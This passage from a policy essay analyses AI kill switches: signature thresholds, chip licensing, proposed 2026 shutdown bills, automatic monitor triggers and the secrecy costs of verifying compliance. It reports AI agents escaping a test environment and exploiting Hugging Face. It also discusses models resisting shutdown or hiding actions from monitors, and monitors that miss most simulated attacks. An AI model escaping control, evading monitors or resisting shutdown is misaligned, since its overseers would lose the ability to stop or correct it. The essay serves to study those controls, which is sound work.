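| Illustration: signatures needed to stop the chips | Shutdown succeeds in a real emergency | False shutdown in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% | 41% |
| Two | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| Three | 94.2% | 0.86% |
| Four | 73.7% | 0.05% |
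| Five | 32.8% | 0.001% |

The best number of signatures depends on how often false alarms occur and how much harm each kind of error does, though three looks like a good compromise. With ten false alarms for every real emergency, two signatures are better than three if a failed shutdown does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false one. At the same rate, four are better than three only if a false shutdown does at least two and a half times as much harm as a failed one.

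People who mainly fear a fast takeover will therefore want to require few signatures, because a failed shutdown could make humanity permanently lose control. Those who mainly fear war between AI powers will want to require more, because a false shutdown could start one. The two groups could disagree about how many signatures to require even if they agreed on every probability in the table.

The results also depend on the governments deciding independently. If three of the five are allies that always vote together, the three-signature rule gives them sole control, because the other two can neither order a shutdown without them nor block one. The chance of stopping the chips in a real emergency then falls from 94.2 to 80 percent, and the chance of a false shutdown rises from 0.86 to 10 percent. Relying on the same intelligence agency or monitoring software has a similar effect, because one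 faulty report can mislead all five governments.

The assumed 0.8 probability that each government acts in time may be too high. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, who thinks incentives discourage using a switch even where it is trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts operations and hurts competitiveness. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a center for AI safety research at Berkeley, adds that people may have to decide before they have all the information. If each government's probability were 0.5, the three-signature rule would succeed only half the time.

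### When refusal stops the chips

Chips that need an operating license stop when key holders refuse to sign, so requiring fewer signatures to keep them running makes them harder to stop. If a license needs *k* of *n* signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 key holders must refuse before the chip stops. With five key holders, a license that needs only one signature keeps the chip running until all five refuse. If the license needs all five signatures, any one key holder can stop the chip.

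*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that a license from any one of several major states could be enough. This would protect each state well against coercion, since it could keep licensing its own chips whatever the others did. But in the illustration, a real shutdown would succeed only 32.8 percent of the time. A government that refused to believe its own AI system had escaped could keep that system running, and so could anyone who stole one key.

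Requiring every signature creates the opposite weakness, because a single missing signature stops the chips. Suppose each of five key holders has a signing system that is out of order 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. At least one signature would then be missing 4.9 percent of the time, even if every government wanted the chips to run. An attacker could also stop all the chips by disabling just one signing system.

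Licenses long enough to outlast a broken connection expire too slowly to stop a takeover that takes only hours, however many signatures are required. Six hours after the key holders stopped signing, 92 percent of chips on the three-day licenses in the earlier example would still be running, as would 75 percent of chips on one-day licenses. These shares could be higher if owners expected a shutdown and renewed early, unless the key holders limited early renewals.

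Nitzberg suggests a much shorter interval, with each chip needing a signal from the authorities every minute. Withholding the signal would stop the chips almost at once, but no official can review a request every minute for millions of chips. Software would have to sign by default until someone told it to stop, and hostile states or a runaway AI system would then target that software. Negotiators could instead set short licenses for the largest training sites and longer ones for chips that run hospitals or payment systems, but an AI system that had already spread to the hospitals' chips could then keep running for days.

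### Signing rules for a shared rulebook

Governments could also agree on rules that the chips enforce automatically. FlexHEGs, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, are proposed secure processors on AI chips that prove or enforce such rules. They might, for instance, refuse to train a model above a certain size unless it had passed safety tests. As governments would have to update the rules, Aarne and Petrie work out who should sign the updates. Their basic arrangement has three parts, to which they would add a fourth if the technology allows it:

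1. **Unanimous changes.** A small set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must all sign any new rule. The manufacturer puts their public keys into the processor when it assembles the device.
2. **Expiring updates.** Each update lasts for a limited time, for example three months. A chip whose owner has not installed a valid update by then locks down.
3. **Majority extensions.** If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the current ones.
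4. **A guaranteed minimum of computation.** When its rules expire, a chip falls back on a permanent set of basic rules. Small clusters of chips could still run anything, and larger ones could run work that the authorities had once approved as safe.

Requiring unanimity makes it hard for one group of states to write rules that target another, but it also lets the approver least worried about AI block every new restriction. A larger group of approvers is likely to include someone even less worried, and to take longer to agree. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect few approvers, and suggest that smaller states could share one approver's seat. Supermajority votes would be faster, but major states would probably insist on having enough votes to block a change, because the others could otherwise write a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one country.

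With majority extensions, no single approver can make every chip in the world lock down at expiry by refusing to sign. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules would have the most to gain from such a lockdown, since only its rivals' chips would stop. If one signature were enough to extend a rule, a state could publicly approve a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for its own data centers. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but among three approvers, any two could still refuse an extension to extract concessions from the third.

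The guaranteed minimum would make expiry much less harmful, and therefore less useful as a threat. Aarne and Petrie compare the minimum to a bill of rights, but they consider it very difficult to build into early flexHEGs and doubt that major states would accept indefinite exclusion from advanced AI research. In a fast takeover, the minimum would also leave an AI system some compute to keep running on. The expiry of rules could not replace an emergency stop either, because more than 99 percent of chips would still be working six hours after approvers stopped signing three-month updates.

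### Would two rival blocs keep the agreement?

Signing rules matter only if states stay in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie test this with a model of two equal blocs. Each bloc can keep to the agreement or secretly break it to get ahead in AI. Once the other side detects a violation, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, while losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither bloc gains by breaking the agreement first if:

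*V* × (1 − *D*) × *w* < 1

Here *V* is the value of winning the race, *D* is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *w* is the probability that the first bloc to break the agreement wins, if there is no catastrophe. Rapid detection keeps *w* close to 50 percent, because the other side can respond before it falls far behind.

| Value of winning (*V*) | Chance of catastrophe in a race (*D*) | The agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning (*w*) is below |
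|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie treat the 74 percent case as reasonable. In that case, a bloc would break the agreement only if it gave itself almost three-to-one odds of winning, which seems unlikely if detection is quick. But if winning is worth three times as much as the agreement, even an equal chance of winning makes defection attractive.

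When *D* exceeds 1 − 1/*V*, the agreement is stable no matter how likely the defector is to win. For a *V* of 1.5, this threshold is 33 percent. The paper gives the threshold as 1/*V*, which does not follow from its own inequality and would mean that deterring defection takes less danger when the prize is more valuable. Aarne and Petrie concede that the conclusion is unrealistic at the extreme, because a bloc certain to win could give up some of its lead to make its AI safer.

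The assumption about catastrophe rests partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. Aarne and Petrie raise this to 10 percent because a race without coordination would be more dangerous and could lead to a great-power war. But the decision depends on what political leaders believe. In September 2026 President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", according to China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026). Even with *V* at 1.5, a leader who put the risk at zero would find the agreement worth keeping only if the first defector's chance of winning were below 67 percent.

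The model also treats defeat by a rival state as no better than destruction by AI, though most governments would surely prefer defeat. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit of 74 percent would fall to 68 percent. A state that is already ahead would find it harder to join than to stay. With *V* again at 1.5, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would join on equal terms only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 percent, so the bloc that is behind might have to offer concessions.

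In the model, binding rules do worse than a verification agreement, in which each side proves its compliance but can still leave. Suppose one bloc finds a flaw that frees large numbers of its chips from the binding rules. Its rival's chips remain restricted, and lifting the restrictions may take a long time. The first bloc can prolong the delay by refusing to sign any change. If this one-sided failure raises *w* from 74 to 90 percent, the binding agreement is stable only when both blocs put the risk of catastrophe above 26 percent. Under a verification agreement, the rival could start racing as soon as it detected the violation.

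However, verification agreements can collapse more suddenly because both sides keep large amounts of unrestricted compute. Aarne and Petrie accept that binding rules would be more stable if a state could win, or cause a catastrophe, within hours of breaking the agreement. They did not find this plausible in 2025. A reader who expects AI to improve itself within days could accept their whole model and still prefer binding rules.

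### The shutdown proposals of 2026

The politicians who proposed shutdown powers in 2026 were mostly responding to AI systems that had escaped their developers' control. In July, OpenAI disclosed that hundreds of its agents had got out of a test environment and exploited weaknesses in the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a kill-switch bill on July 23, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) also mentions the June export controls on Anthropic's models as background.

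The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop their models. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown instruction, and a model's concealment of its actions from monitors. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their consent. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and disobeying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

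In effect, this is a one-signature rule. If the secretary decided like a key holder in the illustration, they would order a shutdown in 80 percent of real emergencies and 10 percent of false alarms. The bill also has gaps that matter in a fast takeover. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. To be covered, a company must offer the technology to outside customers, which appears to leave out a system that a laboratory uses only internally, though the secretary could change the definition. The bill sets no expiration date for a shutdown order.

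Lieu defends the bill as an alternative to improvising in an emergency, and says restrictions would come first, with shutdown only "when nothing less will do". The text requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the secretary would not have to try a restriction first.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the decision to the commerce secretary and sets more limits. The secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading control. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and the secretary could not issue another on the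 same facts. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could apply for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence.

But before a final order, courts could review the case only on constitutional grounds. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. A provisional order that long could begin and end before a judge had the power to examine the evidence for it.

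The FRONTIER Act would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure. This might have prevented the use of export controls in June, but a future administration could try to justify a restriction on other grounds. An order could also apply only to "particular persons or categories of persons", so the government might still be able to cut off foreign users while Americans kept their access. The bill would make the process more orderly but would not remove the fear that the June order caused abroad.

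Anthropic's draft bill would require a court's approval to halt a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington could order a halt only for an imminent risk, with almost the same thresholds of harm as Obernolte's bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports safety advocates' objection that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft.

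Requiring a judge's approval works like requiring another signature. If an official and a judge each decided independently, like the key holders in the illustration, the chance of a shutdown in a real emergency would fall from 80 to 64 percent, and the chance of a false shutdown from 10 to 1 percent. In practice the judge would rely heavily on the government's evidence, so both changes would probably be smaller. Delay is a greater problem in a takeover, even if a court sits through the night.

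American surveillance law offers a compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize a wiretap on a suspected foreign agent without prior court approval, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let officials order a shutdown within the hour and would bring the case to a judge long before 45 days had passed. It would reassure American companies more than foreign governments, which have little reason to trust an American court in a dispute with the United States.

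The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), moved by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would give a minister a comparable power to order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that they posed a catastrophic risk, and would report to Parliament within seven days. Operators could ask the High Court for relief, including compensation, after the government intervened to enforce the rules. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* describes a similar amendment in the House of Lords by the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones.

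Sobel's amendment would also require data centers to hold regular emergency exercises and keep secure channels to the minister. Such preparation can reduce failed shutdowns without making false ones more likely. In the illustration, if practice raised each key holder's chance of acting in time from 0.8 to 0.9, the three-signature rule would succeed 99.1 percent of the time instead of 94.2.

*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The title quotes an argument that a British switch would do nothing about powerful AI systems built in the United States. The objection is sound for those systems, but a British switch could still protect British hospitals and power stations from systems that run in British data centers.

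The objection applies to all national switches. Suppose an AI system has spread to five countries and can survive in any one of them. All five governments have to stop it, so the chance of success is 32.8 percent, the same as under the five-signature rule. National switches avoid giving one state a weapon against another, but they have the same effect as the rule most likely to fail in a fast takeover.

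California has not created a power to order shutdowns. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 18 asked state agencies for recommendations within two months, and the proposals under consideration include mandatory kill switches. If California later gained its own power to stop a model, companies would face two authorities that could each act alone. With the illustration's figures, the chance that a false alarm leads to a shutdown would rise from 10 to 19 percent.

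None of these proposals had become law by late November. Lieu, by then the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers before the new members took their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Democrats had won both chambers in the midterms. Trump had threatened before the elections to veto Democratic legislation, but Giella (2026) points out in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would stop and when using it would be justified.

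### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger could remove the delay of waiting for people to decide. Axios reports that OpenAI changed its emergency procedure after the Hugging Face incident. An AI monitor reads the reasoning agents write as they work and alerts staff to dangerous behavior. The staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. The company says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

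Under an ordinary emergency power, the system keeps running when people are unsure, whereas OpenAI's rule requires a pause. That makes sense in a fast takeover, provided that the monitor detects the danger. For a report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. These attacks were deliberately difficult to catch, but a system capable of taking over would probably be difficult to catch too.

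False alarms add up when many sites use the same trigger. Suppose the monitor at each of 100 data centers has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm every hour. Together the monitors would raise about 88 false alarms a year. If staff recognized 95 percent of these within half an hour, the rest would still cause four or five unnecessary pauses a year. A company might accept that number for its own agents. If each pause also stopped a rival state's chips, the same error rate could cause several international crises a year, and a hostile state could cause more by feeding the monitors false data.

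An automatic trigger is much safer when it stops only its owner's systems, because a false alarm then harms no other state and the owner has a strong reason to adjust the trigger afterward. But the trigger does not help if its owner has switched it off to stay ahead in a race.

Like other circuit breakers, automatic triggers do little against a gradual loss of control. At most, they could prompt a public review when a fixed limit is exceeded, such as a maximum share of official decisions made by AI.

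### Standing emergency powers

Standing powers let an official act without waiting for new legislation, which clearly helps in a fast takeover. In a gradual loss of control, they can make matters worse, because a government could use them to restrict the AI tools that journalists, unions or opposition parties have come to rely on, and could keep renewing the restrictions. The FRONTIER Act requires a new finding for each renewal but sets no limit on the number of renewals.

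A country's standing power to shut down its own AI systems does little harm to its relations with rivals. It may even reassure other states, which can see that someone has the authority to stop a dangerous project. The power creates a danger of coercion when it extends to another country's chips.

An agreement could reduce the conflict by requiring more parties to approve longer shutdowns. Suppose any one of five governments could order a 24-hour pause, but extending it required three signatures. In a real emergency, the chance of an initial pause would be 99.97 percent, and the governments would gain a day to examine the evidence. A false alarm would have a 41 percent chance of causing a one-day pause, but less than a 1 percent chance of causing a longer shutdown. The agreement could also forbid a second pause on the same facts, a rule borrowed from Obernolte's bill.

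Such a scheme would work well among governments on reasonable terms, for which a day's shutdown would mainly cost money. On the eve of a war, a day may be long enough for an attack. Rivals like States A and B would therefore still need the switch to cover roughly equal shares of their compute, and a way to verify that it does.

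## How proof of compliance exposes targets and secrets

To check that a switch covers equal shares of two rivals' compute, each rival has to learn how many chips the other has and where they are. Either could then use these facts to plan an attack on the other's data centers. Access that proves compliance also reveals weaknesses a rival could exploit, a general problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019).

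### The window for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to stop it from arming. The watching state can always spy, and the watched state can let it see more, for example by admitting inspectors or reporting on its factories. If they reach no deal, the watching state may respond with an arms buildup, sanctions or war, all of which are costly.

For a deal to last, the watching state needs a good enough chance of catching violations to deter cheating, but what it learns must not help it so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness, and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal will last, even though both states would be better off with one.

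A much simpler calculation than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how the window can close. Openness runs from 0 (no inspectors) to 100 percent (inspectors go anywhere at any time). Spying alone catches 20 percent of violations, and the chance of detection rises evenly to 100 percent at full openness. The watched state gains 60 from an undetected violation and loses 40 if it is caught, so it complies when the chance of detection is at least 60 percent. The watching state values the deal at 50. An attack is worth 20 to it without inspections and 70 at full openness.

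| Illustration | Minimum openness | Maximum openness | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 60% | Yes |
| An undetected violation is worth 160 instead of 60 | 75% | 60% | No |
| Inspections reveal more secrets, so an attack is worth 95 at full openness | 50% | 40% | No |
| Inspections reveal as many secrets, but spying alone catches 40% of violations | 33% | 40% | Yes |

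In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two states bargain repeatedly over what each will get, and the limits on openness depend on that bargaining. They also work out a version in which both states can arm, with similar results. They assume that monitoring never raises a false alarm. A few false alarms would change little, but many would make a deal hard to sustain, because a state could be punished despite complying. This could be a serious problem for AI, where a permitted training run may look much like a forbidden one.

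In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal only compliance, no matter how tempting it is to cheat. Deals become difficult when inspectors also see other secrets.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programs and protected Saddam.

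At the time, the United States was secretly helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow the regime. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. High-level American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

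The case is strong evidence that a government may refuse inspections even when it has no forbidden weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse and there would have been no war. This is less convincing, because they report that Iraq planned to resume its programs once sanctions ended, which would have given it a reason to refuse permanent inspections anyway.

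Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. France insisted on inspections before it would accept limits on land and air forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its military stocks were. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and its ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they learned this. The interwar case is evidence that the trade-off between proving compliance and keeping secrets affects which weapons states agree to limit.

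American and Soviet officials wrote about the trade-off throughout the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also reveal more American secrets. A 1963 American paper described the main Soviet concern as a military one, that access to Soviet territory might give the United States more targets and make it better able to destroy Soviet weapons in a first strike.

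In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile and bomber forces, but neither could accept the inspections this would have required. The later SALT I agreement succeeded because it limited missile launchers, which satellites could by then count, and did not limit the missiles themselves. The comparison supports the theory, though the Soviet Union had another reason to reject the freeze, which would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States.

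The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that inspections can become acceptable. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that they could not accept Soviet visits on the same terms. They settled for less access and, at the exit of one Soviet missile factory, a sensor that could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one. Soviet leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them.

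Coe and Vaynman chose settings that differ in period, weapons and type of state. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The documents leave little doubt that officials worried about the trade-off, but are weaker evidence that it mattered more than the other reasons for refusing a deal.

### What a data center inspection gives away

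AI data centers are easy to count because they are large, but they can serve both civilian and military purposes. An inspector may therefore have to look inside, where permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips.

| What a declaration or inspection reveals | How it helps an inspector | How it helps a saboteur, thief or competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Shows where to send inspectors, and which sites on satellite images nobody has declared | Gives a saboteur coordinates, and tells a spy whose employees to recruit |
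| Power and cooling | Shows how many chips the site could run, as a check on the declared number | Shows which chillers, generators or power lines a saboteur should hit to stop the whole site |
| Chip count | Allows comparison with sales records and with agreed limits | Tells a rival how far ahead or behind it is, and how much a strike would destroy |
| Network layout | Shows whether the chips could work together on one large training run | Shows a hacker the ways in, and a competitor how to build a similar cluster |
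| Workload | Shows whether the site is doing forbidden work | Reveals which sites serve the armed forces, and when a new model is due |
| Algorithms | Allow an inspector to rerun part of the training and compare the results | Let a competitor copy methods that took years to develop |
| Model weights | Allow tests of what the model can do | Give a thief the finished model, and a hacker the chance to search it for weaknesses |

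Some rules require inspectors to see more than others. Inspectors can verify a limit on the number of chips by counting them, but to verify a limit on what models can do, they may need access to the weights, the most valuable asset at the site. Theft of the weights could also make a fast takeover more likely, because the thief may guard them less carefully than the developer did.

Inspectors could also do damage during a visit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) warns that a state could plant backdoors in infrastructure it develops jointly with a rival. Monitoring equipment inside a data center would be an obvious place for a backdoor.

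Some of the exposure is avoidable. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend building AI data centers away from sensitive military installations and from other computing, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, and perhaps only randomly chosen racks of chips in them. Separate sites would protect secrets better but be easier to attack, since an enemy could destroy a country's AI chips without hitting anything else.

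### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli military campaign. Amazon rents computing to businesses and governments, including the US military. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes these as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war.

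The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that others can take over if one fails, but in the UAE the strikes seriously impaired two of the three zones. At least 25 Amazon services were down and 34 more were running poorly, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region. Chan (2026) notes in *Iran's revenge* that, unlike some of Amazon's software failures, the strikes did not cause worldwide disruption.

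Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack in Bahrain was deliberate and meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The Revolutionary Guards later gave other reasons, describing one strike in Bahrain as a response to assassinations (Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*) and another, in July, as retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant (w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026)). Amazon did not confirm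 the July strike on its status page.

The London defense institute RUSI thinks Iran very likely targeted the UAE data centers on purpose. Its *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests three possible motives: to impose economic costs on the Gulf states and the United States, to disrupt or learn about military computing, and to unsettle the public by interrupting daily life. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the data centers. No outside observer has established whether the strikes affected American military work.

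The attacks show that commercial data centers are now targets in war, but they are not evidence that arms control would make them targets. No AI treaty had required Amazon to declare its sites, and nothing indicates that any declaration guided the drones. Iran found these data centers although Amazon does not usually disclose even how many it has.

The case therefore suggests that declaring the location of a large data center reveals less than it might seem to. Iran apparently did not know what the sites were used for, but an inspection of workloads could reveal this. An enemy with this knowledge could target the sites that matter most to the armed forces. It could also choose to spare purely civilian sites, so inspections could either help or harm civilians.

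### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, applied the lessons of arms control to AI in *Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 article in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* (Daley, 2026). He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance and let a joint body monitor it. Both countries could keep developing AI, and each would get warning of what the other was doing.

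The first of Daley's three warnings is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. A monitor that checks whether a training run stays below a threshold could also learn how fast a country can mobilize its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

Daley also warns that better analysis of monitoring data means better spying. Even a series of brief compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly if a rival combines the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power-use data. The rival can also store the data and wait for better AI to analyze it. A government therefore has to consider what its reports might reveal years later.

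The third warning is that politicians decide how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no measurement could show that seven inspections were enough and three were not. The treaty the two powers signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

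Daley's main claim is that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves its rival unsure whether it is complying. The rival country's opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and makes the first government more afraid of espionage.

Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to help, as satellites did with SALT I. By Daley's argument, they might not help if they also make inspections more revealing. In the last row of the illustration, better spying lowers the minimum openness to 33 percent and makes a deal possible. But if the same AI tools also help the watching state learn more from each inspection, so that an attack at full openness is worth 120 instead of 95, the maximum openness falls to 30 percent and no deal is possible. Satellites helped because they improved detection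 without giving anyone new access to secret facilities. AI that analyzes inspection data could improve both detection and espionage.

Nobody has yet observed this cycle in an AI agreement, and the INF Treaty is evidence that governments can escape it. American negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under the new inspection plan, but they accepted the plan because they judged the remaining risk tolerable. Leaders may find it harder to accept such a risk with AI if they believe that one undetected training run could decide the contest. Daley concedes that a state expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to join.

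Daley's remedies include monitoring that separates proof of compliance from other information, and joint technical tests before negotiations begin. An international group of scientists did such work on nuclear testing for two decades, but AI negotiators would need results much sooner.

### Visible sites, hidden sites and neutral inspectors

Supporters of verification can reply that declaring large data centers reveals little, because rivals already see them from space. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that this is mostly true above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because the cooling equipment at that size is distinctive. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site of about 1 megawatt uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or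 hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

Public information also leaves large gaps. The research group Epoch AI has located sites that hold only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, though, and intelligence agencies surely know of more. A complete declaration could still help an attacker, especially by revealing smaller sites. Satellite images also can't show algorithms or model weights.

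States have declared very sensitive locations before. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But each superpower also had missile submarines at sea that the other could not easily find. A country that trains its best AI at three or four sites has no such reserve unless it keeps copies of the weights and enough spare chips elsewhere. Supporters of MAIM, who want AI projects to be easy to sabotage, would see this exposure as an advantage.

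A second reply is that secrecy is more dangerous than disclosure, because rivals will assume the worst about what they cannot see. In Iraq, for example, the government hid things to protect itself, and the United States concluded that it was hiding weapons. Rivals in AI would have plenty of reason for similar suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain without a known owner even after a thorough search of the records, enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips each. They think a site that large would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule it out.

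However, inspections of declared sites do little to calm fears about hidden ones, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge about their own proposal. Baker gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which at first concentrated on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite IAEA inspections.

Finding hidden data centers takes other methods, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' records, infrared images and inspections of suspicious buildings. The trade-off is worst for inspections, because a suspicious building may be a military base with no AI chips. The proposal for "anytime, anywhere" inspections failed in the INF talks for the same reason. Hidden sites are thus a good argument for the kind of openness that governments are least willing to accept.

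The Gulf strikes may make the problem worse. A government that has watched drones destroy data centers has good reason to spread its chips over many small sites or put them underground. Its rivals could not easily tell whether it was protecting itself from attack or preparing to break an agreement.

Neutral inspectors, a third possible answer, could in principle solve the problem completely, because they would see everything and tell the other side only whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman accept this but note that each side has to trust the inspectors to report violations and keep everything else secret. In Iraq, for example, the CIA penetrated the United Nations inspection teams.

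The IAEA's record is more encouraging. Baker found no known major failure of its stronger system, which gives inspectors more power to investigate undeclared sites. But the agency finds such sites partly through tips from national intelligence services, so even a neutral body may depend on intelligence from the rivals.

How much an inspection exposes also depends on what the inspectors pass on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would create a joint technical body to monitor compliance and require it to give the United States and China all the information it received or produced, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Each government could then check the evidence itself, but the body would keep almost none of either country's secrets from the other. A body that reported only its verdict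 would reveal much less, but a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have to accept a finding of compliance without seeing the evidence.

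## Secrecy for fast response and openness for slow trends

A monitoring body that reports only its verdict protects both governments' secrets but leaves everyone else with almost nothing to study. In an emergency this may do little harm, because the people stopping a runaway AI system need the details and the public mostly needs instructions. The lack of detail does more harm in a gradual loss of control, which people can recognize only by comparing many events over many years. Some of the most useful records for that comparison come from emergencies, so officials who keep an incident secret, even for good reasons, also withhold evidence that later critics would need.

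### What responders have to keep quiet

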